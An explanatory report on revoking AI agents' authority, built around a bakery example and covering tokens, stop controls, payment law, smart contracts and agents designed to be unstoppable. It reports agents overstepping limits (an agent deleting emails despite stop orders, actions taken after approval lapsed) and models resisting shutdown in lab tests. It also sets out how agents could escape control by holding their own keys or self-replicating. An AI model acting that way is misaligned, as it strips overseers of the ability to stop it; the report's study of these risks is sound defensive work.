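She does not have to wait for a token to expire or tell the bank anything. The forwarder can also enforce limits that the bank cannot, such as refusing any payee not on her list of suppliers.

This arrangement suits AI agents because they may not be able to keep credentials secret. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues worry that a clever enough prompt will get an agent to reveal its keys. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, proposes an "Agent Policy Enforcer", a program without any AI that would hold the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou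 and Zhang (2026) survey research systems with similar designs. In one, SUDP, the user approves a precisely described operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only that operation.

Switching off the forwarder doesn't stop an agent that has another way into the account. An agent that saw the bank password during setup, for example, could still use it. If the provider runs the forwarder, the owner is again relying on the provider to cut off the agent's access. And if the forwarder breaks down, no payments go through.

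### Permissions that end with the task

All of these methods require someone to revoke the agent's permissions. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws permissions automatically once the agent no longer needs them. It is meant for coding agents, which often get broad access for a whole job even though they need some of the files for only a few minutes. Portico sits between the agent and its tools. A written contract for each job lists what the agent may use from the start, what else it may request, and which events end each extra permission.

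In one example, the agent must add a time limit to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it asks for a second source file, Portico checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that allows specific operations on that file. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the handle, removes it from the options it shows the agent, and refuses any further use of it. The agent cannot extend the permission by giving a good reason, because only events from a trusted source count, such as a test that Portico ran itself.

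Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file whose permission should have ended, Portico blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. In a separate scripted test, the agent tried to write to files through expired handles. Portico blocked all six attempts, and the other version carried them out. The results were the same in six further cases with a live model, which involved files, version control and network access.

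Those results are close to true by definition, because a system that cancels permissions will block their use. They show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work. The effect on task completion is more informative. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra permissions, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under Portico, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. Under a version of Portico that never granted extra permissions, they finished only about a fifth of the runs. The failures had several causes, including contracts that were too narrow and agents failing to ask for what they needed. In a smaller test on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 runs under Portico and all 42 under a version that never withdrew permissions.

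A bakery could use the same idea more easily, because buying flour is more predictable than writing software. The agent might get access to the hauliers' portal when the mill confirms an order and lose it when the flour arrives. The owner would then have fewer live permissions to find if she wanted to revoke them all. She still could not take back what the agent had learned. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records keeps what it read after losing its credential.

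### When the agent has passed its authority on

When the owner withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, the freight sub-agent's authority should end too. Otherwise an agent could escape revocation by delegating all its authority to a copy of itself at 9:59. The service that receives the sub-agent's request therefore has to know where the authority came from. The proposal for capability tokens would put a reference to the parent token in each new one, so that the service could follow the chain back to the owner and refuse the request if any link had been revoked. But companies have no common format for recording these chains. According to *AI Identity* (2026), both a project of the American standards agency NIST and industry guidance describe this as an obstacle to adoption.

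A chain does not help if the agents use the owner's login. Suppose the purchasing agent gave the sub-agent the bakery's password for a haulier's portal. The portal would identify anyone using that password as the bakery. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare this to telling a friend your personal code for a nightclub, because you cannot shut her out without changing your code, and the club cannot tell which of you came in. They call this impersonation rather than delegation. The owner can change the password, but that locks out her staff too, and an agent that can still read the bakery's email might request a new one.

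The usual remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent acting for them. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends these tokens. They would let the haulier reject the agent and still serve the bakery.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller framework built on OAuth and a related login standard. The user issues a signed credential that identifies her and the agent, describes the agent and its limitations, and lists what it may do and in which settings. Anyone who deals with the agent can verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. South and colleagues also propose turning instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules, because an agent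 can easily misread an instruction in a prompt. In one example, an assistant has separate credentials for work and private life. The user could then revoke one and keep the other.

A signed credential shows who granted which permissions, but someone still has to work out what each party loses when a grant ends. Parakhin considers this harder than setting up the chain of delegation. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues list revocability among the seven requirements for delegation that they take from the computer scientist Marc Stiegler.

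| Requirement | At the bakery |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | The purchasing agent can delegate freight without a long wait for approval |
| Attenuated | It can pass on freight booking but keep the power to buy flour |
| Chained | The sub-agent can delegate a single booking further |
| Composable | An agent can use permissions from the bakery and the mill in one request |
| Revocable | The owner can end one grant and leave the others, unless the network is down |
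| Accountable | Everyone who delegates can name who is responsible for that grant |
| Cross-organisation | All this works between companies that do not trust each other |

Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue that forbidding an agent to delegate to sub-agents backfires. The agent can instead share its password or pass off another agent's requests as its own, and the records will then not show who did what. A ban could therefore leave the owner with a sub-agent she cannot see and cannot dismiss on its own.

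### A sub-agent with two customers

Suppose the freight sub-agent also works for a brewery. Both businesses' agents have authorised it to use a freight exchange, an online market where hauliers offer space on their lorries, and it has passed that access on to a tracking agent at another company. If revoking the bakery's grant cancels everything further down the chain, the brewery can't ship its beer either, but cancelling only what appears in the provider's own records can miss agents that another company runs.

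Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, published a rule for such cases in August. It treats every grant as an arrow from the giver to the receiver:

1. Start from the principals, follow the arrows, and list every agent they lead to.
2. Remove the arrow for the withdrawn grant and make the list again.
3. Revoke the agents that were on the first list but are not on the second.

If G is the network of grants and e is the withdrawn grant, the agents that lose their authority are reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}). When the bakery withdraws its grant, the arrows from the brewery still lead to the sub-agent and on to the tracking agent, so both keep their access to the exchange. Without the brewery, both would lose it.

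A system has to apply this rule to each permission separately. The brewery's grant is a reason to leave the sub-agent on the freight exchange, but not to let it charge a lorry to the bakery. Zhu and Wang add that a shared agent must explicitly switch to the authority that remains, or it could keep relying on the one that has ended.

Suppose the bakery and the brewery both leave on the same morning. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, it revokes nobody, because each time the other business still appears to support the sub-agent. The system has to remove both arrows before it makes the second list. In a test on nearly 40,000 randomly generated sets of withdrawals, checking them one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

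Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a common toolkit for making agents work together. In all 320 withdrawals that affected an agent with a second source of authority, VERA kept the agent running, while cancelling everything downstream cut it off. Cancelling only within one company's records missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary. Each grant carries a digital signature, so a haulier could check the result without asking a central registry. The check took less than half a second for a network of 2,000 agents.

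The tests don't show how common shared agents are, because the researchers designed the workflows themselves and the 500 recorded runs repeated only 25 combinations of workflow and input. Twenty-eight LangGraph applications by other developers provide some evidence. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow diagrams from the applications' code, and 31 contained a component with more than one source, though these diagrams may not match what the software does when it runs.

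VERA's rule also assumes that one surviving grant is enough to keep a sub-agent authorized. If the sub-agent needed approval from both the bakery's purchasing agent and its accountant, losing either approval should stop it, which would require a different rule. Liu and colleagues also leave notification to other systems, so the exposure window remains. If the company that runs the sub-agent learns at 10:08 of a 10:00 revocation, VERA can identify exactly which agents to stop, but the sub-agent has already had eight minutes to book lorries.

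## Actions already under way when authority is withdrawn

At 9:58, a bakery's AI agent asks a payment service to pay a packaging firm €4,200. The service checks the agent's access token and puts the payment in a queue. At 10:00, the bakery's owner revokes the agent's authority by pressing "Stop". The owner receives accurate confirmation that the provider has cancelled the agent's task, that the agent's program has closed, and that the payment service had revoked the token by 10:03. The payment still goes to the bank at 10:15, because the service had already checked the token and sends the whole queue under its own login.

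An action's commit point is the moment after which it will take effect even if authority is withdrawn. None of the owner's steps affected the queue. Cancelling the task only stopped the agent from planning anything new. Closing the program ended the work on one computer, but the queue was on another. Revoking the token blocked new requests, but the payment service had checked the token at 9:58 and did not check it again. A shorter token lifetime would not have helped either, because the agent used the token while it was valid.

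Where the commit point falls is partly a design choice. If the payment service never checks authority again after accepting a payment, the owner's revocation comes two minutes too late. If it checks once more before sending the queued payments, she can revoke authority until 10:15.

### Telling the agent to stop

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to interrupt it, but this can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began wiping her personal inbox. She ordered it to stop twice, in different words, and it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote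 in a post quoted in the Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

According to Yue's explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when it shortened its record of a long conversation to make room. Tom's Hardware describes the agent wiping the inbox, while the database records only an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts rely on what Yue reported.

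A typed "stop" is text that the model has to interpret, whereas killing the process works regardless of that interpretation. Yue's last resort worked because each deletion had its own commit point, so the emails the agent had not yet reached were safe. The bakery's owner has no machine she can reach to shut down, and doing so would leave the payment queued anyway. In some laboratory tests, models have also acted to avoid being stopped, so revocation should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

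### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents on frameworks, which are toolkits that carry out the model's requests and include controls for approving, cancelling and timing out its actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small scripted workflows with no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. An action counted as having happened only once it reached its commit point, for example when an email left for delivery.

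The most serious failure involved approvals. Suppose the bakery's agent wants to change mills. In a single step, it asks the owner to approve a contract with the new mill and emails the old mill to end the current arrangement. The framework pauses the contract but sends the email in parallel, while she is still reading. If she rejects the contract, she has no mill. All five frameworks that can request approval before an action had this flaw. (CrewAI asks for feedback only afterwards.) Deciding faster would not help the owner, because the email goes out before the framework can receive her answer.

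Cancellation failed in some form in all six frameworks. Typically, the cancellation didn't reach the separate thread running the tool, so the action went through after the framework had reported stopping. In LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, an action just before an approval request ran twice because the framework restarted the step once the user approved. A bakery could therefore pay the same invoice twice. These failures are avoidable, since three other frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it, and OpenAI's did not allow time limits on tools it could not interrupt.

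Khan then tested whether real models trigger the approval failure by running four models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tend to provoke it. An action went through during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model put the two actions in the same step. Khan repeated the runs with SoundGate, a separate program outside the framework that holds each action until the user has decided, and no action went through during the pause.

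The 18 percent failure rate depends heavily on the task, so it is not an estimate for everyday use. On customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, models mostly made changes one at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as publishing software and announcing it, the model issued both requests at once in all 500 runs. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but no user in those reports described an action going through during an approval pause. SoundGate can hold only the actions that developers route through it.

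A good stop control also leaves an accurate record. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, lists guarantees that a stop should provide. Tests covered three of them: no new tool or model request starts, open approval requests close, and helper agents stop too. The tests did not settle whether the model later receives a true account of what happened. In one fault, when a stop closed an approval request, the model received the message "denied, do not retry". If the bakery owner had only paused her agent, it might treat such a message as her refusal to pay the packaging firm and leave the invoice unpaid when it resumed.

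### Checking authority at the commit point

SoundGate waits for a decision, but an owner can approve an action and change her mind before it happens. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the service carrying out an action check the authority for it at the commit point. The service needs one complete justification: the approval is still live, the relevant facts are still true, any earlier steps are finished, the action about to happen exactly matches what the owner approved, and nobody has closed the route to the action.

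All these parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves a flour order at Friday's prices. The mill then raises its prices, and she approves an order at the new prices but withdraws that approval an hour later. A system that checks the parts separately finds a live approval from Friday and current prices from the withdrawn approval, so it lets the order through even though she has no live approval at the new prices.

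The check and the action must also happen as one indivisible step. In tests where one service held the approvals and another held the records to be changed, both were checked just before the change, but the change still went through if the approval ended after the check.

Seventeen security advisories, all for flaws the vendors have since fixed, suggest the problem is real. In twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had approved it. Thirteen of the seventeen concern OpenClaw, the agent Yue used, so they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are in other products.

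Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a withdrawal themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the test program withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agents received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority when the service itself did not check.

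| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's security filter refused some requests. A notice worked well with the three stronger models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, which GPT did after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it sent the change together with its preparation, before the notice could arrive.

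Even a perfectly obedient agent could not have prevented some of the failures. LangChain, a popular framework, collects the user's approval and then runs the action without checking again or giving the model a turn in between. In these tests, LangChain carried out all 28 changes whose authority had lapsed, but none of them when Santos-Grueiro's check was added.

Measuring success by finished tasks can hide changes that an agent made after losing its authority. In a small test on benchmark tasks such as returning a purchase, the official scoring gave every such change full credit because it compared only the final state of the database.

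The check added less than a millisecond, on average, to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. It has a more important drawback when different companies handle the approval and the action, as with the bakery and its bank. In Santos-Grueiro's prototype, the approval service then issues a single-use reservation, which the other service uses when it acts. Like a short-lived access token, the reservation can be used until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval first.

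### Finding out whether everything has stopped

The bakery's agent has dealt with a bank, a payment service, several supplier portals and a freight sub-agent. A check at one of them tells the owner nothing about the others. Zhu and Wang describe a protocol for establishing whether a withdrawn grant can still cause anything anywhere:

1. A central record retires the original grant. From then on nobody can issue or pass on new authority under it.
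2. The system lists every service through which the grant could still have an effect, and everything that might carry its authority, including queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials that the agent gave to others.
3. Each service puts up a barrier and rejects any action under the old grant that arrives later. If it accepted an action before the barrier went up, it issues a receipt for it.
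4. The system accounts for each message in transit between services. Every message must have exactly one recorded end: the recipient accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
5. A verifier combines the evidence and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The barriers are still needed after the grant is retired, because an action that the agent scheduled beforehand may already carry all the authority it needs. The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report nothing pending while a message is in transit between them. If the payment service checks its queue just after sending a payment and the bank checks its inbox just before receiving it, both will be empty.

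At 10:05 the evidence might look like this:

| Service | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Barrier up since 10:01, and a receipt for a €900 payment accepted at 10:00 | Stopped |
| Payment service | €4,200 still in the queue | Not stopped |
| Packaging firm's portal | No reply | Cannot tell |

The overall answer is "not stopped", because a known pending action outweighs missing evidence. Once the payment service removes the €4,200 and puts up its own barrier, the answer becomes "cannot tell" until the packaging firm supplies evidence. Zhu and Wang do not allow a system to treat a long silence as success.

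A barrier works only if the late request can be traced to the old grant. In the bakery's case, the payment service sends queued payments under its own login, so the bank would see an ordinary payment from a regular customer and accept it. The payment service must either stop the payment or include with it a reference to the grant under which the agent requested it.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the outcome they had specified in advance. The most useful comparison was between ways of stopping an action that a separate process had already scheduled. In both cases that used cancellation alone, the process confirmed the cancellation but the action still went through. It also went through in the one case that retired the grant without a barrier. In both cases that combined retirement with a barrier, the service rejected the action. It did so again after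 a restart, and when a process with an outdated copy of the records tried to act. Since the action was the same each time, the barrier made the difference. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the records' digital fingerprints so that the alterations would not be obvious.

The tests ran locally, with no real bank or supplier, and the "effects" were entries in a file. They show that the protocol works as designed when every service takes part, but not how many services would take part.

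That is the main obstacle to using it. If a service offers no status query, barrier or reliable expiry, it is impossible to tell from outside whether it holds a pending action. Most small suppliers' portals are probably like this today. The list of services must also be complete, and the bakery's would lack the haulier accounts that the sub-agent opened without telling anyone.

"Cannot tell" is still more useful than a false "stopped", because the owner then knows whom to call. It should also make her careful about retrying, since Zhou and Zhang point out that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can carry it out twice. If the mill never confirmed the agent's last order and the owner places it again by hand, she might receive 80 sacks instead of 40.

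### When the law treats a payment as final

Payment law has its own commit points, which need not coincide with the moment when the money moves.

| Rule | Payment | Last moment to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Payment Services Directive (2015), Article 80 | Ordinary bank transfer | Before the payer's bank receives the order |
| Same article | Transfer scheduled for a later date, or direct debit | End of the business day before the agreed date |
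| US Uniform Commercial Code, section 4A-211 | Wire transfer, mainly between businesses | While the bank still has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order |
| US Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Regular preauthorised payment from a consumer's account | Three business days before the scheduled date |

If the agent scheduled a transfer for Tuesday, the owner can revoke it until the end of Monday. If it scheduled the transfer for Monday afternoon, she can revoke it only until the end of Friday. After that, she needs the bank's agreement, even though the money is still in the account.

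The €4,200 payment may be harder to stop than the queue suggests. A payment service that starts transfers from a customer's account at another bank may count as a payment initiation service under EU law. The payer then loses the right to revoke on giving that service consent, which in this case the agent gave at 9:58 on the bakery's behalf. The service might still be willing to take the payment out of the queue, but under the directive a revocation at that stage also needs the packaging firm's agreement. (A business can agree on different rules with its bank.)

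The directive gives payers more control over future payments. A payer can withdraw consent to a whole series of payments. Any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it, so the bank has good reason to act quickly on her notice.

American law sets no fixed deadline for canceling a wire transfer. A cancellation works if it gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order, which for the sender's own bank generally means before it executes the order. This standard suits a clerk processing paper orders better than a computer that executes orders within a second. After acceptance, a cancellation works only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it without agreement. Once the recipient's bank has also accepted, even agreement is not enough unless the payment was unauthorized or made by certain kinds of mistake,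 such as paying twice or paying the wrong person.

The consumer rule would cover a household whose agent had set up a monthly payment, but not the bakery's account. The household could stop a payment due on Thursday by notifying the bank on Monday. If it gives notice by telephone, the bank can ask it to confirm in writing within 14 days of the call.

These deadlines protect the recipient but disadvantage the payer. A mill that has received payment wants to ship without worrying that the bakery will take the money back. Without finality, it might demand a deposit or wait several days before shipping. The case for finality is weaker when software sends a payment within seconds of deciding on it, because the payer has much less time to catch a mistake. But the mill cannot see how the bakery reached its decision, and it needs just as much to know when it can ship.

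### Preventing, reversing and compensating

Before the commit point, the owner can prevent an action. Afterwards she may be able to reverse it, which restores the earlier state, or compensate for it, which adds a new action to offset the harm. Suppose that at 9:55 the agent ordered €1,600 worth of the cheap flour:

| Remedy | What happens | Cost to the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The mill's portal checks again before confirming and rejects the order | Nothing |
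| Reversal | The mill cancels the order before loading and returns the full price | Nothing but a phone call |
| Compensation | The mill delivers, then takes the flour back at 85 percent of the price, and the bakery pays €90 for the return | €330 |

Zhu and Wang's protocol can return "stopped" while 40 unwanted sacks are on their way to the bakery, because the mill accepted the order before the barrier was in place. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate task that needs its own authority.

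Once the owner cuts off the agent's access to the mill's portal at 10:00, the agent can no longer cancel the orders it placed there. She could let it cancel them first, but then an agent she no longer trusts would still be able to buy. It would be safer to set up a second login in advance that can cancel orders but not place them, and to give the agent no access to it.

Database designers have a standard way to plan for compensation. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem divided a long transaction into steps and gave each step a compensating action. If the process fails halfway, the system runs these actions in reverse order. The bakery would pair a flour order with a return, a lorry booking with a cancellation, and an invoice payment with a refund request. The owner would cancel the lorry before returning the flour, since a lorry already on the road costs more with every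 hour.

A second step cannot adequately undo some actions. If the agent told the mill that the bakery would pay up to €480 a tonne, the bakery cannot take that information back. A refund depends on the recipient, who may refuse or be insolvent, and on a blockchain there may be no operator who can return the money. Consumers in the EU have a legal right to get a direct debit in euros refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. The separate direct debit scheme for businesses offers no such refund, so the bakery should find out which scheme its suppliers use before it lets an agent sign the mandates.

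The owner can also move the commit point later. She might ask the mill to treat the agent's orders as drafts until 4 p.m., so that at 10:00 she could still cancel a 9:55 order without anyone's permission. The mill might charge for this, or sell the flour to another customer before the order becomes final. Either may be acceptable for routine orders placed a week ahead, but not when the bakery needs flour the next morning.

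## Code that its makers cannot stop

The bakery's owner can call the bank, the payment service or the mill, because somebody can change the rules their computers follow. She may have nobody to call if the agent pays through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically.

Suppose the provider's next offer works this way on Ethereum, a blockchain built for such programs:

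1. The provider publishes the program on the blockchain, a record of which thousands of computers keep identical copies. The program gets its own address, where it can hold money.
2. The bakery sends €5,000 worth of a digital currency to that address.
3. To buy flour, the agent sends the program a message signed with the agent's cryptographic key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
4. Each computer runs the program, which checks the signature, the price (at most €480 a tonne) and the remaining balance.
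5. If all three are in order, the computers record a payment to the mill.

No single operator can change the amount, because the others would reject that operator's version of the record. Nobody can edit the program either, because a program's address on Ethereum, unlike a person's, has no key that could sign an instruction to replace the code. Such a program is immutable and can only do what its published functions allow.

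If those functions include one that removes the agent at the owner's request, her revocation at 10:00 should take effect within about a minute. If the provider left that function out, her notice still legally ends the agent's actual authority, but the program checks only the signature, so the agent can keep buying until the €5,000 is gone. She can only stop sending money, which is a good reason to pay in €5,000 a week rather than €20,000 a month.

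Immutable code can still let an owner revoke authority. A removal function built into the code protects the owner better than a "Disconnect" button, which the provider could take away. Many digital currencies already let a user give another program a spending allowance and set it back to zero without asking anyone.

### Keys, pauses and upgrades

Builders often keep some control over a smart contract, if only because they expect to find mistakes in it. They have to write each control into the code before they publish it.

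| Control | Who can revoke | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's key: some functions obey only one key | Whoever holds the key | A thief gets the same powers, and if the key is lost nobody has them |
| Pause function: one key stops all payments | The key holder, until payments resume | The holder can freeze honest users' money |
| Upgrade path: a permanent address forwards each message to a second program, which the key holder can swap | The key holder, who can rewrite any term | The new program might send all the money to the key holder |
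| Delay: a change takes effect 48 hours after its announcement | The same person, two days later | A thief can read about a planned repair and exploit the flaw first |

If the provider holds the key, the bakery's owner again depends on the provider to stop the agent. Builders can divide control so that, for example, three of five people must sign. This protects against one dishonest key holder, but it protects less well against a determined thief. In March 2022 hackers obtained five of the nine keys that controlled withdrawals from Ronin, a network that served a video game, and took about $600 million.

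One control can also undermine another. An immediate pause lets the key holder stop a theft, and a two-day delay before upgrades gives users time to leave if they dislike a change. But if the pause blocks withdrawals, the key holder can pause the contract, announce a bad change and keep everyone's money inside until it takes effect.

A builder can lose a control that the code still contains. Ethereum programs could once delete themselves if they included a particular instruction. A network upgrade in March 2024 changed that instruction, which still sends the program's money away but no longer deletes a program that was already published.

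### The case for leaving out every switch

Some builders deliberately keep no control at all. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can change the terms can change them in their own favour, so users have to trust that person.
2. Even an honest person may give in to a bribe, a threat or a court order.
3. If nobody can change the terms, there is nobody to bribe or threaten.
4. Users can read the code before they commit money, and the same code will still be running next year.

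This fixes a weakness in Schelling's bet, which somebody could pay to call off. It also matters more as the sums grow, because a thief would go to a lot of trouble to steal a key that controls $100 million.

Some people want AI agents that no one can switch off, and *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) found that their main motive was distrust of human managers. The study draws on interviews with thirteen people who had deployed agents on blockchains or in sealed hardware, and on ten public talks. One developer said that people trust such agents with investments because no human holds the keys, so no one can suddenly sell everything. Another valued an agent that keeps carrying out a group's policy as members come and go.

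The argument is weakest at its last step, because few users can read the code and experts miss mistakes in it. The problem is worse with an AI agent. A patient expert can check every line of a program that pays €480 on delivery, but reading the code around a language model does not reveal what the model will decide. Hu and colleagues point out that people who lock such a model away from human interference must trust the model instead of its operator. The case for immutability is therefore much stronger for the bakery's payment program than for the agent that uses it.

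### The DAO

In the spring of 2016, thousands of investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a smart contract called The DAO. It was meant to be an investment fund without managers, whose investors would vote on which projects to fund. Its published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it.

When The DAO's code paid out an investor's share, it mistakenly sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. An attacker exploited this with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. Because the balance had not yet gone down, The DAO paid again. With a balance of 100, ten rounds would pay out 1,000.

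On June 17 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The DAO's own rules kept the money in a separate account for about four weeks, so the community had time to argue about what to do. Some thought the attacker had merely used the code as written, and that undoing the result would make every other contract on Ethereum less trustworthy. Others thought no investor had agreed to let the money be taken this way.

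The second group won, and on July 20 most of the network's computers switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. The operators had agreed on a different record of who owned what, but nobody had found a way to stop The DAO's program. A minority refused to switch and kept using the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether.

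Immutability thus depends on what the operators are willing to run. Enough of them together can override any program, but they seldom do. The DAO, which they rescued, held about 14 percent of all ether on a network that was a year old. In November 2017 a user accidentally took ownership of a shared program that hundreds of digital wallets relied on, and destroyed it. This made about 514,000 ether unreachable, then worth some $150 million. The wallets' owners asked for a similar rescue and did not get one. A bakery with €5,000 stuck in a contract is therefore unlikely to get one.

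### Tornado Cash

Blockchains are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see its payments. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides the connection between payer and recipient. Users deposit equal amounts into a pool and later withdraw to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. This is as useful to a thief as to someone who wants to give privately to a controversial cause. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the ability to change the main pools.

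In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, including the addresses of its contracts. According to the Treasury, North Korean hackers had used the service to launder more than $455 million. Americans could no longer use it legally and its website went offline, but the contracts kept working for anyone who sent them messages directly.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute allowed the government to block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. The court reasoned that property can be owned, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody, including the developers who wrote them, could keep anyone out of the immutable pools, so the pools were not property. The court also rejected the government's alternative arguments that the pools were contracts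 or services. A contract needs at least two parties, and the pools had nobody on the other side. The judges acknowledged that the statute predated such technology and left Congress to update it.

The decision concerned one statute and only the contracts that nobody controlled. A pool with an owner's key might well count as property, so a developer who worries about sanctions has a reason to throw away the key. Doing so also removes the only means of stopping a thief.

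The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month a trial judge in Texas barred it from enforcing the earlier designation. But people who give up control of a program can still be liable for having released it in that form. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court did not accept his inability to stop the pools as a defence, because he had helped to build them without any means of preventing abuse. Pertsev appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

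Immutability once protected ordinary users of Tornado Cash. Holders of a Tornado Cash token could still vote on parts of the system outside the main pools, and in May 2023 an attacker tricked them into approving a proposal that gave him a majority of the votes. He could then take tokens that voters had locked in the voting contract, but not the deposits in the pools, because no vote could change the pools.

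### Agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent cannot simply run inside a smart contract, because a language model needs far too much computing and a public blockchain cannot keep the agent's passwords secret. Some builders instead use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the machine's administrator look inside or interfere. The chip can also issue a signed certificate identifying the running program, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped the program.

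In October 2024 members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research company, used this hardware to give an agent called TEE_HEE exclusive control of an account on X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the handover:

1. The makers gave the sealed program the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it generated itself.
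2. It did the same with the X account and linked that account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every existing session.
4. The chip issued a certificate that included the account's name, as evidence that the program had taken over.

The makers had to block all the usual ways to recover an account, which are the same ways the bakery's owner would try. But they set the program to release the account's credentials to them seven days after launch.

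| What the agent used | The makers' control | Who else could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| X account | None for seven days, then full | X |
| Key to its digital wallet | None, with no planned release | Nobody, but the key is useless if the agent stops |
| Its program and memory | They could not alter them while the agent ran | Nobody, short of stopping the machine |
| The machine | They could unplug it at any time | Whoever hosted it |
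| The language model | They chose the supplier, OpenRouter | OpenRouter |

For a week, the makers could not post as the agent or delete its posts, but they could end the experiment by unplugging the machine. Doing so might also have left the wallet's contents out of everyone's reach. A bakery whose agent kept €5,000 in such a wallet would have to either let the agent keep buying or stop it and perhaps lose the money. The seal is also imperfect, since researchers have published several attacks on this kind of hardware. Flashbots acknowledges these attacks but considers its own products unaffected.

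*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, presents the agents of a project called Spore.fun as a working example of AI that no human can stop. The agents run in sealed hardware, issue their own digital tokens to raise money, and create new agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes responsibility for such agents as spread across model suppliers, chip makers and token holders, none of whom can stop them.

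A person who had worked on Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that it had a kill switch: the server stopped running an agent if the market value of the agent's token fell for two weeks. Another interviewee said that most agents of this kind would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to outside services. Hu and colleagues still list "no kill switch" as the default, since builders have to add one deliberately and a kill switch defeats much of the purpose of such agents. One developer added that it is difficult to prove that a stopped agent will never start again somewhere else.

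### How an agent could outlast its suppliers

Whether outsiders can stop an agent depends on how easily it can replace what they take away. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools that a person pays for | Close the program or cancel its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own bills | Shut down the machine or account it runs on |
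| 3 | Rent new machines and copy itself to them | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
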